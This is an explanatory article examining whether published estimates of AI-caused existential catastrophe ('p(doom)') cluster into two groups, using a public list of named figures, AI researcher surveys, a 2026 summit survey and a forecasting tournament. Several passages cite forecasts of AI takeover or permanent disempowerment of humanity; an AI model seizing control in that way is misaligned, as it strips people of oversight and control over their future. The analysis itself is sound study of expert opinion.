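# Do published estimates of AI catastrophe form two clusters, and does their average mislead?

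## What is a p(doom) estimate, and what is a bimodal distribution?

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another outcome that permanently ruins humanity's future. Researchers, company leaders and forecasters have published many widely differing estimates. The AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance at 99.99%, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, an explainer from September 2026. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, put it below 0.01% in 2024. The average of the two is about 50%, an estimate that only a handful of well-known people have given.

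Two people's estimates are not enough to tell whether opinion as a whole has split into a low cluster and a high one. The most outspoken people in a debate often hold views far apart, while everyone else may fall in the middle or near one end. To find out, we need to know what people are estimating and what counts as a cluster.

### What a p(doom) figure covers

A probability has a definite meaning only if the speaker specifies an event and a deadline. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, takes this point from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who found that many expert forecasters are too vague to be held to account. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, makes the same complaint about p(doom) and recommends dropping the term.

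People use "doom" to mean different things. Some mean the death of every human being, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice*, defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", which people could survive. A reader replied to King with an invented conversation between Alice and Bob, who both think AI will very probably take power away from humanity and are not much worried that it will kill everyone. Although they agree, Alice gives a p(doom) of 90% because she counts disempowerment as doom, and Bob gives 5% because he counts only extinction.

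One person can also give very different figures for different events. In 2023 Paul Christiano, who had led research at OpenAI on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), estimated about a 20% chance of an AI takeover and about a 50% chance that humanity would have "irreversibly messed up our future" within ten years of building powerful AI.

Estimates of p(doom) cover different periods, which are easily confused. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, wrote on 8 September 2026 that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put his own estimate above 10% "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction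 math*, quoted Hubinger correctly but a few lines later restated his estimate as a greater than 10% chance by 2030. If the yearly risk were constant, a 10% chance over ten years would mean a little over 4% by the end of 2030. King lists versions of p(doom) that cover five to ten years and others that cover 80 to 200, and adds that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means a catastrophe at any time in the indefinite future.

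Harford describes a set of forecasts that specify both an event and a date. In the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project that involves Tetlock, AI programs estimate the chance that AI will cause losses of various sizes. They put the chance that it will kill roughly a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050, so twenty more years raise the upper bound tenfold. These forecasts don't belong in a count of human opinion, but human estimates also depend on the deadline.

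Then there is the question of whether the speaker takes very capable AI for granted. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. If AI could cause a catastrophe only after someone had built AGI, then for any given deadline

p(doom) = p(AGI) × p(doom, given AGI)

Someone who gives AGI a 20% chance this century, and thinks it would end in catastrophe half the time, has an unconditional p(doom) of 10%. Their conditional p(doom), which assumes AGI is built, is 50%. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, reached his 2023 estimate of about 20% partly by similar reasoning. He gave human-level AI a 50% chance within a decade, and thought it more likely than not that AI or people would then turn the technology against humanity at scale. Doubts about whether language models can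 ever lead to AGI lower the unconditional figure but not the conditional one.

A published estimate may differ from what the person believes. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and express fear in private. That is one insider's account, and there are also pressures to overstate. Harford counts grabbing attention and building a reputation among the usual reasons for making a forecast. Some people hold two figures. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose 10% to 20% is among the most quoted estimates, said in 2024 that his own assessment was above 50% and that the lower range allowed for the opinions of others.

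Hinton has also told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability "is really just making a wild guess", and Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". King dislikes the term but defends putting numbers on one's own uncertainty, such as a 60% chance of going to a party tonight. The critics are right that these estimates aren't measurements, but we can still ask whether they form one cluster or two without assuming that any of them is accurate.

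### How the term spread

The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have been the first to write "p(doom)", in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and AI. Tyler used it as a sceptic. A 2010 comment warned readers against asking for a p(doom) from an organisation that raises money by promising to save the world. AI safety researchers were using the term in published conversations by late 2021. It became common in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and Hinton and Bengio began warning publicly about AI. That December, the *New York Times* called it a "morbid new statistic".

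Most of the public first encountered p(doom) in September 2026. Coxon's resignation post drew over 110 million views on X, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, and Hubinger's reply greatly intensified the reaction. The mathematician Timothy Gowers was drafting a post on extinction risk at the time and had to start again because the subject "suddenly became a hot topic" (*How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, 2026). Axios reported that people inside a laboratory can use a 10% p(doom) as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while people outside compared it with a one-in-ten chance of an aircraft disaster and took it as a safety warning.

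### Where the estimates come from

Published estimates come from public statements, surveys and forecasting tournaments. Public statements are the most visible. Named people give figures in interviews, posts and essays, each with their own definition of doom. In a survey, researchers put the same question to many people, who usually answer anonymously. The main example is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In a forecasting tournament, the organisers ask for probabilities of defined events by set dates, and may let participants argue with each other and revise their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which had 169 participants and included a question on the chance of extinction through AI by 2100.

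### One peak or two

Suppose ten people answer the same p(doom) question, and their answers are 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 5, 6, 25 and 50 percent.

The mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number, which here is 100 divided by 10, or 10%. The median is the middle answer when they are listed in order. With ten answers, it is halfway between the fifth and sixth, which are both 3% here. A mode is a peak of the distribution, a value around which answers are denser than on either side. This group has one mode, at 3%. The distribution is skewed, meaning that it stretches much further on one side of its peak than on the other. The answers of 25% and 50% make up the long tail and contribute 75 of the 100 points in the sum.

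Nobody in this group answered between 6% and 25%, yet the mean is 10%. So an average that few people gave as their answer doesn't prove there are two clusters, since one peak with a long tail can also produce it. Estimates of an unlikely event easily take this shape, because nobody can answer below 0% and there is plenty of room above. In the 2023 ESPAI, the mean answer on extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment within 100 years was 14.4% and the median was 5%. That gap could come from a tail or from a separate high cluster, and the mean and median aren't enough to determine which.

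If the last four people change their answers to 85%, 90%, 90% and 95%, the group has one peak at 3% and another at 90%, with nobody in between. A distribution with two peaks and a dip between them is called bimodal. The mean is now 37.4%, which is 34 points from the nearest answer. The median is still 3%, even though four of the ten people have gone from doubting catastrophe to being nearly certain of it, because the median depends only on the middle answers when all ten are put in order.

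Estimates can be widely spread without being bimodal. Ten answers of 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95% cover nearly the whole scale but have no peak.

### The log-odds scale

A percentage scale squeezes together estimates near 0% and 100%. Estimates of 0.01% and 5% are only about 5 percentage points apart, although the second is 500 times the first. Log-odds spread out the estimates at both ends. The log-odds of an event are the natural logarithm of its odds, p/(1−p), where p is the probability that it happens.

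| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.6 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.2 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.2 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.6 |

Equal steps on the log-odds scale correspond to equal amounts of evidence. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability, a person multiplies the old odds by how many times more likely the evidence is if the event is coming than if it is not. Evidence that is nine times more likely if the event is coming moves someone from 10% to 50%, but moves someone at 1% only to about 8%. Both have moved 2.2 units in log-odds.

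The difference affects how much anyone can learn from a rough guess. One reader of King objected that p(doom) figures are accurate to within a factor of ten at best, so nearly any figure is compatible with everything from 0% to 100%. Another replied that probability is a "geometric scale", on which a factor of ten either way from 10% covers roughly 1% to 50%. The second reader's arithmetic works if the factor applies to the odds. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and multiplying those odds by ten gives a probability of 53%, while dividing them by ten gives 1.1%. That range is wide, but it excludes both Yampolskiy's and LeCun's figures.

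Averages also change with the scale. For the first group of ten answers above, averaging the log-odds and converting back to a probability gives about 5%, half the ordinary mean. Distances change even more. The gap from 0.01% to 5% is 6.3 units of log-odds, and the gap from 5% to 95% is 5.9, so low estimates that look close together in percentages can be as spread out in log-odds as the rest of the estimates. An estimate of 0%, which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has given, can't be plotted in log-odds because its value is minus infinity. Anyone who plots published estimates this way has to leave his out or substitute a small number, and the choice of number determines how far he lands from everyone else.

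## How are the figures that named people have given in public spread out?

An online encyclopedia's article on p(doom) includes a list of people's figures. On 5 December 2026 the list had 39 names, including company founders, computer scientists, philosophers, two technology journalists and a live streamer. People get onto it by stating a number in public and having a volunteer editor notice, so it isn't a sample of expert opinion, but it has enough figures to show how public statements are spread out.

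### From 39 entries to 37 values

Of the 39 entries, 16 are single numbers and 14 are ranges, such as the 10–25% listed for Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. The other nine are bounds, such as "more than 80%". So that all the entries fit on one axis, each range is treated as its midpoint and each bound as the number it states. Amodei's range becomes 17.5%, and "more than 80%" becomes 80%.

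Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind are excluded because they have said only that the risk is above 0%, which is compatible with nearly every other figure on the list. Lila Ibrahim, another Google DeepMind executive, would also say only "It's not zero" when Fortune (2026) asked. Hinton is included at 10–20%, which puts him in the low group, although his second figure, above 50%, would not.

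That leaves 37 values. In this table the upper limit belongs to each band, so 10% falls in the first row.

| Band | People | Values (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 13 | 0, 0, 0.01, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5.5, 7.5, 10, 10, 10, 10 |
| 10–20% | 6 | 12, 15, 15, 15, 17.5, 20 |
| 20–30% | 3 | 27.5, 27.5, 27.5 |
| 30–40% | 0 | |
| 40–50% | 5 | 50, 50, 50, 50, 50 |
| 50–60% | 0 | |
| 60–70% | 1 | 70 |
| 70–80% | 3 | 75, 75, 80 |
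| 80–90% | 4 | 85, 85, 90, 90 |
| 90–100% | 2 | 95, 99.95 |

The mean is about 36% and the median is 20%. Twenty-two people are at 27.5% or below, five are at exactly 50%, and ten are at 70% or above. Those ten account for 63% of the sum used to calculate the mean.

No value lies between 27.5% and 50%, so the mean of 36% falls in a gap. The people whose answers cover 36% gave very wide ranges. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive, are listed at 5–50%. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, and Holden Karnofsky, who used to run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, are listed at 10–90%. Hubinger's "more than 10%" technically covers 36% too. Without the five wide ranges, the other 32 values still have a mean of 36%, but their median falls to 15% and the gap widens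 to 20–50%.

The table's shape depends partly on where the bands begin and end. Four people gave exactly 10%, and moving them to the second band would leave nine people in the first band and ten in the second, making the peak at the low end look flatter. The gap would remain with different bands, but it depends on who is included. Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster who isn't on the list, put the risk at 35% in March 2023, almost exactly the mean. The low values also look less tightly grouped in log-odds, and the two zeros can't be plotted on that scale.

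### What the speakers said

These eleven entries cover the low, middle and high parts of the list. The first six speakers have founded or worked for AI companies.

| Speaker | Date | Statement | Value used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, then at Meta | April 2024 | Less likely than an asteroid wiping us out | 0.01% |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | More than 10% that AI kills all humans within the next decade | 10% |
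| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | September 2025 | 25% that things go "really, really badly" | 17.5% |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | May 2011 | Maybe 5%, maybe 50%, that badly made AI causes extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI | 27.5% |
| Jan Leike, then at OpenAI | 2023 | Agreed with an interviewer's guess of more than 10% and less than 90% | 50% |
| Emad Mostaque, founder of Stability AI | December 2024 | 50%, over an undefined period | 50% |
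| Grady Booch, software engineer | December 2023 | As likely as all the oxygen in the room moving to one corner | 0% |
| Yoshua Bengio, computer scientist | July 2023 | About 20% that it "turns out catastrophic" | 20% |
| Paul Christiano, alignment researcher | April 2023 | 46% that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI | 50% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | April 2025 | 70–80% | 75% |
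| Dan Hendrycks, Center for AI Safety | 2023 | More than 80%, up from about 20% two years earlier | 80% |

Hubinger's statement comes from a post quoted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). Several of the others appear in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page of quotations that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-wrote. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is listed at more than 95%, so the page is a critic's selection. Of Hinton's figures, for example, it quotes only the one above 50%.

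Nobody on the list who leads or works for a large AI company has a value above 50%. Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, is at 5% and Elon Musk is at 15%. Most of the ten people at 70% or above are academics, such as the physicist Max Tegmark, or run organisations that warn about AI, as Hendrycks does. Two of the ten used to work at large AI companies, Kokotajlo at OpenAI and the computer scientist David Duvenaud at Anthropic, where he led a safety team. People may leave when their estimate gets high enough, or staff may keep high estimates to themselves, and the list doesn't show which. Outsiders also gave some of the lowest values on the list, including Booch and the investor Marc Andreessen.

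Estimates differ widely even within the high group. Yampolskiy has gone as high as 99.999999%, or odds of about 100 million to one, while Yudkowsky's lower bound of 95% is odds of 19 to one. These figures are only about five percentage points apart. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* describes even 99.999% as "an insane degree of confidence". Kokotajlo said in 2023 that people who put doom below about 20% were "being very unreasonable", and 18 of the 37 values are below 20%.

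### How an answer becomes a number

Amodei doesn't seem to have given the list's figure of 17.5%, which is the midpoint of a 10–25% range. In July 2023, Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying there was a risk, "maybe 10% or 20%", that things would go wrong. By June 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) put his estimate at 10–25%. In September 2025, he answered 25% when an interviewer asked for his p(doom), a term he said he hated, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). He also gave a 75% chance that things go "really, really well", which leaves nothing for outcomes in between. The list's range combines answers from two different years, and its midpoint is well below his latest answer.

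Hinton's place in the spread depends on which of his statements is used. In a 2025 interview, he agreed with Musk on a 10 to 20% chance that AI takes over, TechSpot reported. In the same interview, he said the probability of a takeover was very likely more than 1% and less than 99%, according to Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*. The first range has a midpoint of 15%, which puts him in the low group, and the second has a midpoint of 50%, which puts him in the middle one.

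A single entry can also shift the median. An earlier version of the list had Bengio at 50%, his estimate of the chance of human-level AI within a decade, instead of 20%, his estimate for catastrophe. With the old figure, the mean would rise by less than one point, but the median would jump from 20% to 27.5%, because Bengio's 20% is the middle of the 37 values and the next one up is 27.5%.

### The five people at 50%

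Two of the five values at 50%, which look like a third group, are midpoints of 10–90% ranges, and nobody in either case said 50%. Leike's interviewer offered the range as a rough guess, adding that he hadn't spent much time pinning it down, and Leike replied that he would probably give the same one. Karnofsky wrote in 2022 that, assuming transformative AI arrives very soon, he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover under 10% or over 90%. He was describing which views he found reasonable, so placing him at 50% wrongly treats his statement as a forecast.

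The other three did give numbers near 50%, but they weren't answering the same question. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Safety Institute, gave his 50% in October 2026, conditional on someone creating superintelligence. Mostaque called the outcome a coin toss and set no deadline.

Christiano's 46%, which the editors rounded up, counts permanent dystopias and unwise commitments as well as takeover and extinction. In the same post he gave 22% for an AI takeover, 20% for most humans dying within ten years of powerful AI, and 11% for most humans dying because of a takeover. Any of those three would put him in the low group. He also warned that his answer might be 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. The last of these falls in the gap between the two groups. He asked readers to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure.

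The middle group is weak evidence of a third body of opinion, because three of its five members (Christiano, Irving and Karnofsky) were assuming that very powerful AI gets built, and the other two gave either a borrowed range or an open-ended guess. The low and high groups depend less on midpoints. Nine of the ten values at 70% or above are single numbers, lower bounds or narrow ranges that lie entirely above 50%, and the tenth, Yampolskiy's, is a range that is even narrower in percentage points.

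### Dates, events and people

The entries span 15 years. Legg's comes from an interview that appeared on LessWrong on 17 May 2011, though the editors date it to 23 May 2025, when someone looked it up. Nine entries have no date, and only five come from 2026. Several people have since changed their estimates, so an old entry may misstate what its speaker thinks now. Hendrycks's estimate rose from about 20% to more than 80% between 2021 and 2023. Aaronson's was 2% in March 2023 and 5–50% in October 2026, but the newer range depends on the definition of doom and includes cases in which humans doom themselves with AI playing a causal role. Christiano's entry dates from 2023. Axios reported that when he joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, he wrote that he expects humanity to lose control permanently if it builds superintelligence "without more robust alignment", but he gave no number.

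The events differ as much as the dates do. Hubinger's 10% was for the death of all humans by 2036. A software engineer who goes by the name 15 gave less than 1% for extinction by 2100, saying he expects people to keep finding ways to intervene. Amodei's "really, really badly" could include outcomes that nearly everyone survives. Hubinger's 10% chance of extinction in ten years may well be a more alarming forecast than Amodei's 17.5%, even though the higher number makes Amodei look more worried.

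Every name also counts equally. The technology journalists Casey Newton and Kevin Roose gave 5% and 10%, the streamer Destiny gave 5%, and Lina Khan, the former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, gave 15%. Without these four, the mean rises from 36% to about 40% and the median from 20% to 27.5%. Some researchers who have given figures are missing from the 39, such as Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, who said in 2023 that her chance of dying from AI before 2100 was something like 20%. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, is also missing. He has called the underlying risk "pretty high" but hasn't put a number on it.

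### A grouping by reasoning

William Leiss and Richard Smith, who wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Human Extinction Risk*, sort public estimates differently. Their Simon Fraser University chart, *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, has four groups based on people's views about controlling AI from outside. The "tractable" group thinks external control is enough, the "serious" group thinks the problem is solvable with effort, the "severe" group thinks external control is inadequate, and the "near-certain" group thinks alignment can't be solved. Leiss and Smith plot ranges as ranges, so they don't have to turn Leike's range into 50%.

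They also mark people who build or fund the systems in question. Their note on conflicts of interest describes a narrower group, people who lead or co-founded companies building frontier AI, and adds that the mark is an observation about professional constraints, not an accusation of dishonesty. Investors like Andreessen, who funds AI companies but doesn't run one, fit the first description but not the second.

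The four groups aren't evidence of how many clusters there are, because Leiss and Smith chose the categories before placing anyone in them. They also drew on interviews, social media posts and other public statements, much the same material as the encyclopedia's editors used, so the chart isn't an independent check on the list. It is more useful for distinguishing people who give the same number for different reasons. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* gives the example of one person whose p(doom) is high because they think the world mostly can't prevent a catastrophe, and another whose p(doom) is high because they think it can but won't. If both said 80%, a histogram would put them in the same bar.

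## What do surveys and forecasting tournaments show?

Everyone who takes a survey answers the same question, so surveys avoid some of the problems of the list of public statements, such as comparing one person's estimate of extinction with another's estimate of things going badly. But each survey covers a different group. The typical answer is under 1% in one and about 50% in another, so how the answers are distributed within each group matters as much as the group's average.

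*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported an early poll, sent to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. Some people were worried about superintelligence and others dismissed it as science fiction, and Müller and Bostrom wanted to find out "what the distribution of opinions actually is". Later polls gave very different results depending on whom they reached. In a 2019 survey of 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, the median respondent gave a 2% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. In 2021 Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked people who work on long-term AI risk how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The median of the 44 answers to this broader question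 was 30%.

### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

AI Impacts ran its largest survey in October 2023, inviting people who had published at any of six leading AI venues in the previous year (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). The invitations offered payment and gave few hints about the content, so that people's worries about AI would have little effect on who accepted. Of those contacted, 2,778 people (15%) took the survey. The researchers looked for signs that respondents held different views from non-respondents and found nothing large enough to change the results much, though critics dispute this.

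The survey asked everyone to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each person then received one of three questions about extinction. The most general asked for the chance that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It set no deadline and didn't assume that anyone would build human-level AI. Of the other two, one added a limit of 100 years and the other specified that humans fail to control advanced AI. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, all four wordings gave similar results in 2023, with a median of 5% for three of them and 10% for the other.

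The general question went to 1,321 people, whose median answer was 5% and whose mean was 16.2%. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) calculated from the public data that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, and the full range from 0% to 100%. So at least one respondent in twenty answered 0%, and no more than one in twenty went above 70%. Among the named people who have given figures in public, nine of 37, or nearly one in four, are above 70%.

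Half the respondents answered 5% or less, and Grace and colleagues report that 47% answered 10% or more, so at most about 3% answered between 5% and 10%. This dip almost certainly comes from people's preference for round numbers, not from a disagreement between two camps. The lower half contributed at most 2.5 points to the mean of 16.2%, so the 47% who answered 10% or more must have averaged somewhere between 28% and 35%. Most of their answers were moderate, and a small number were close to certainty.

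The answers to the general question therefore appear to have one peak at the low end and a long tail. That tail could still contain a smaller peak at a round number such as 50%, which would barely affect the median or the mean.

AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) charts every respondent's answer to the five-outcome question in the 2022 survey. Each person is a column divided into five bands, and the columns are ordered by the probability given to the worst outcome, shown in black. Only 9% of respondents gave that outcome at least a 50% chance, while 48% gave it at least 10%. That leaves 39% between the two levels, so the black band grows from 10% to 50% of a column over about two-fifths of the chart, probably in steps because so many people choose the same round numbers. If researchers had formed a low camp and a high camp, the band would stay thin across most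 of the chart and then jump.

The table sets those researchers beside the 37 public figures from the online encyclopedia's list.

| Chance given | AI researchers, 2022 (559 people) | Named people, 2026 list (37 values) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 52% | 24% |
| 10% to below 50% | 39% | 35% |
| 50% or above | 9% | 41% |

The two groups have similar shares in the middle row but differ at the ends, especially in the top row, which includes 41% of the named people and 9% of the researchers. The questions weren't identical. The researchers were assuming that human-level AI will exist, which should push their answers up, but having to divide 100% among five outcomes may have pulled them down. Neither effect seems likely to account for a difference this large.

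The upper tail has also changed over time, while the median has not. The median chance given to the worst outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Only 3% of respondents gave that outcome a chance of 50% or more in 2016, and AI Impacts called the growth of this group the most notable change between 2016 and 2022. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share answering 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. Part of that fall could come from a change in the sample, since AI Impacts invited authors from two venues in 2022 and from six in 2023. But the 2023 respondents who had published at the original two venues held very similar opinions to the rest.

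Many respondents also held mixed views. In 2023, almost two-thirds put some probability on both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes of human-level AI. Of the 68% who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, nearly half still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Among the pessimists, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance. A second chart by Grace and colleagues orders 800 randomly chosen respondents by overall optimism, and their answers range from extremely optimistic to extremely pessimistic, with mixed views in between.

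Only about 10% of these researchers said they had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human AI. Those who had thought more about AI risks gave higher chances of extremely bad outcomes, while seniority made little difference. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that answers to many questions were so far apart that few of them can be close to the truth.

AI Impacts has since published results from a 2024 wave in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The subtitle summarizes the findings as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The distribution described above comes from the 2023 wave, which had over a thousand more respondents.

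Kauk gave the same general question to 241 large language models, and their answers formed a single tight cluster. Their median was 10.0%, which lies between the researchers' median and mean, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The standard deviation, a measure of how far answers typically lie from the mean, was 4.6 percentage points for the models and 23.0 for the researchers. Kauk doesn't treat the models' answers as independent judgments, since they probably reflect published polls and other human writing, and warns that AI systems may convey a consensus that doesn't exist among people.

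### AI safety leaders in 2026

People who work on existential risk give much higher figures than AI researchers in general. In February 2026 the Centre for Effective Altruism asked attendees of its Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders in that field, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Fifty-nine agreed to share their answers publicly.

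The median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and the most common band was 20–29%. Nine people (15%) answered 70% or more. The organisers described the distribution as skewed, with a long tail of high estimates, but noted a secondary cluster from 50% up. A second peak therefore looks more plausible in this survey than in the others.

The organisers reported that the middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%. Together with the range and the median, these figures divide the respondents into four equal groups of about 15 people each and show how close together the answers in each group are.

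| Quarter of respondents | Answers | People per percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 5–14% | 1.6 |
| Second | 14–25% | 1.3 |
| Third | 25–50% | 0.6 |
| Highest | 50–95% | 0.3 |

The density falls at every step, as it would with one low peak and a long tail. Any second cluster has to be a bump inside the top quarter, for example at exactly 50%, which many people choose when they feel very unsure. About 15 people answered 50% or more, and nine of them answered 70% or above, leaving around six between 50% and 69%. With so few people, two or three changing their answers could create or remove the bump. One peak with a long tail is the safer description, but a small second peak is possible.

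Respondents could also read the question in different ways. It doesn't mention AI, and one respondent said most of their probability came from indirect effects of technological progress, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. A third said they wouldn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even with no people like us around. Some of the gap between low and high answers must come from these differences in what people counted.

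Differing expectations about when AGI will arrive explain little of the spread. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033. Respondents who expected it sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, so AGI dates account for about 6% of the variation in those estimates.

Critics of the survey focused on who was invited. One commenter argued that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, encouraged them to read memos by prominent members of the same circle, polled them, and then presented the results as the views of leaders in AI safety. The commenter estimated that the invitees represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Another listed groups that care about the risk but don't belong to the circle, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, campaigners for a pause in AI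 development and academic machine-learning researchers. An attendee thought that about half of the listed groups were decently represented.

The organisers accepted that an event about existential risk selects for people with certain views. They disagreed that the memos had much effect, since attendees had voted on which ones to feature and many had probably answered the survey before reading any. They said their main impression was of a wide range of views. The memos mattered more for the parts of the survey on where to spend money and effort, because several urged more work on the danger of people using AI to seize power. They seem less likely to have moved anyone's estimate from 20% to 70%.

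The selection clearly affected the low end, though. The lowest answer at the summit was 5%, which was the median answer among AI researchers in the 2023 ESPAI. Including the missing groups would probably have added answers at both ends, because people connected with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have given some of the highest public figures and academic researchers tend to give lower ones. A more complete survey might have looked more like two clusters, or just more spread out.

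*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people who attended an event on the subject at Harvard University. Before the event, their median answer fell in the 40–60% band and their mean was 50.5%, ten times the median answer AI researchers gave to a nearly identical question in 2023. The write-up attributes the difference to several factors, including self-selection, small changes to the question, the use of bands instead of free answers, and more than two years of progress in AI. The audience's median and mean could come from answers grouped near the middle, spread evenly, or split between values close to 0% and values close to 100%.

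The published surveys cover a broad population of researchers and several self-selected groups of worried people, but no self-selected group of people who think the risk is negligible. Sceptics are often unwilling to give a number, and some argue that making such forecasts is a mistake.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

More than half of the participants in the XPT, which ran from June to October 2022, were superforecasters, people with a track record of accurate short-term predictions. The rest were mostly specialists in AI, in nuclear or biological risks, or in existential risk generally. The organisers gave participants background material, including earlier expert estimates where these existed, and rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Participants debated each other before giving their final answers.

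The tournament asked about risks from every source. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that, for all sources combined, the median domain expert saw a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the population falling below 5,000.

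The 88 superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.38% for extinction through AI by 2100. The median was 3% for the AI experts, 2% for the experts in nuclear and biological risks, and 4.75% for the 15 general existential-risk experts. Grace and colleagues quote these medians with confidence intervals, which indicate how much a median might shift if the organisers had recruited different people of the same sort. The interval runs from 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters and from 0.49% to 10% for the AI experts. These intervals overlap slightly, and the AI experts' interval is wide because there were few of them.

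The tournament also shows how strongly forecasts depend on the event and the deadline, because the same people forecast several of each. These are the medians for risks from AI.

| Event and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
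| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

For 2100, the AI experts' median for catastrophe is four times their median for extinction, and the superforecasters' is between five and six times as high. Changing the deadline affects the estimates more than changing the event. When the deadline moves from 2030 to 2100, the AI experts' median for extinction rises 150-fold and the superforecasters' rises 3,800-fold. If an AI expert gave a figure for catastrophe this century and a superforecaster gave one for extinction this decade, their estimates would be about five orders of magnitude apart, and more than half of that gap would come from the difference in event and deadline.

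The medians also don't show that superforecasters and experts form two separate clusters. The group medians differ by a factor of about twelve at most, while members of the same group can differ by far more. A later Forecasting Research Institute study, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, had two well-separated groups, with forecasts of 20% and 0.12%, but the institute had recruited those 22 people because they disagreed.

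The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared forecasts with outcomes on 38 short-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall, which gives no reason to trust one group's extinction estimate more than the other's. However, accuracy on events within three years is only weak evidence of accuracy on a question that runs to 2100.

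### The XPT answers by order of magnitude

Half of the superforecasters put the probability of extinction by 2100 between 0% and 0.38%, a narrow range when plotted in percentages. An independent blogger replotted the tournament's data on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step is a tenfold change in probability. The highest superforecaster estimate was 100 billion times the lowest one above zero.

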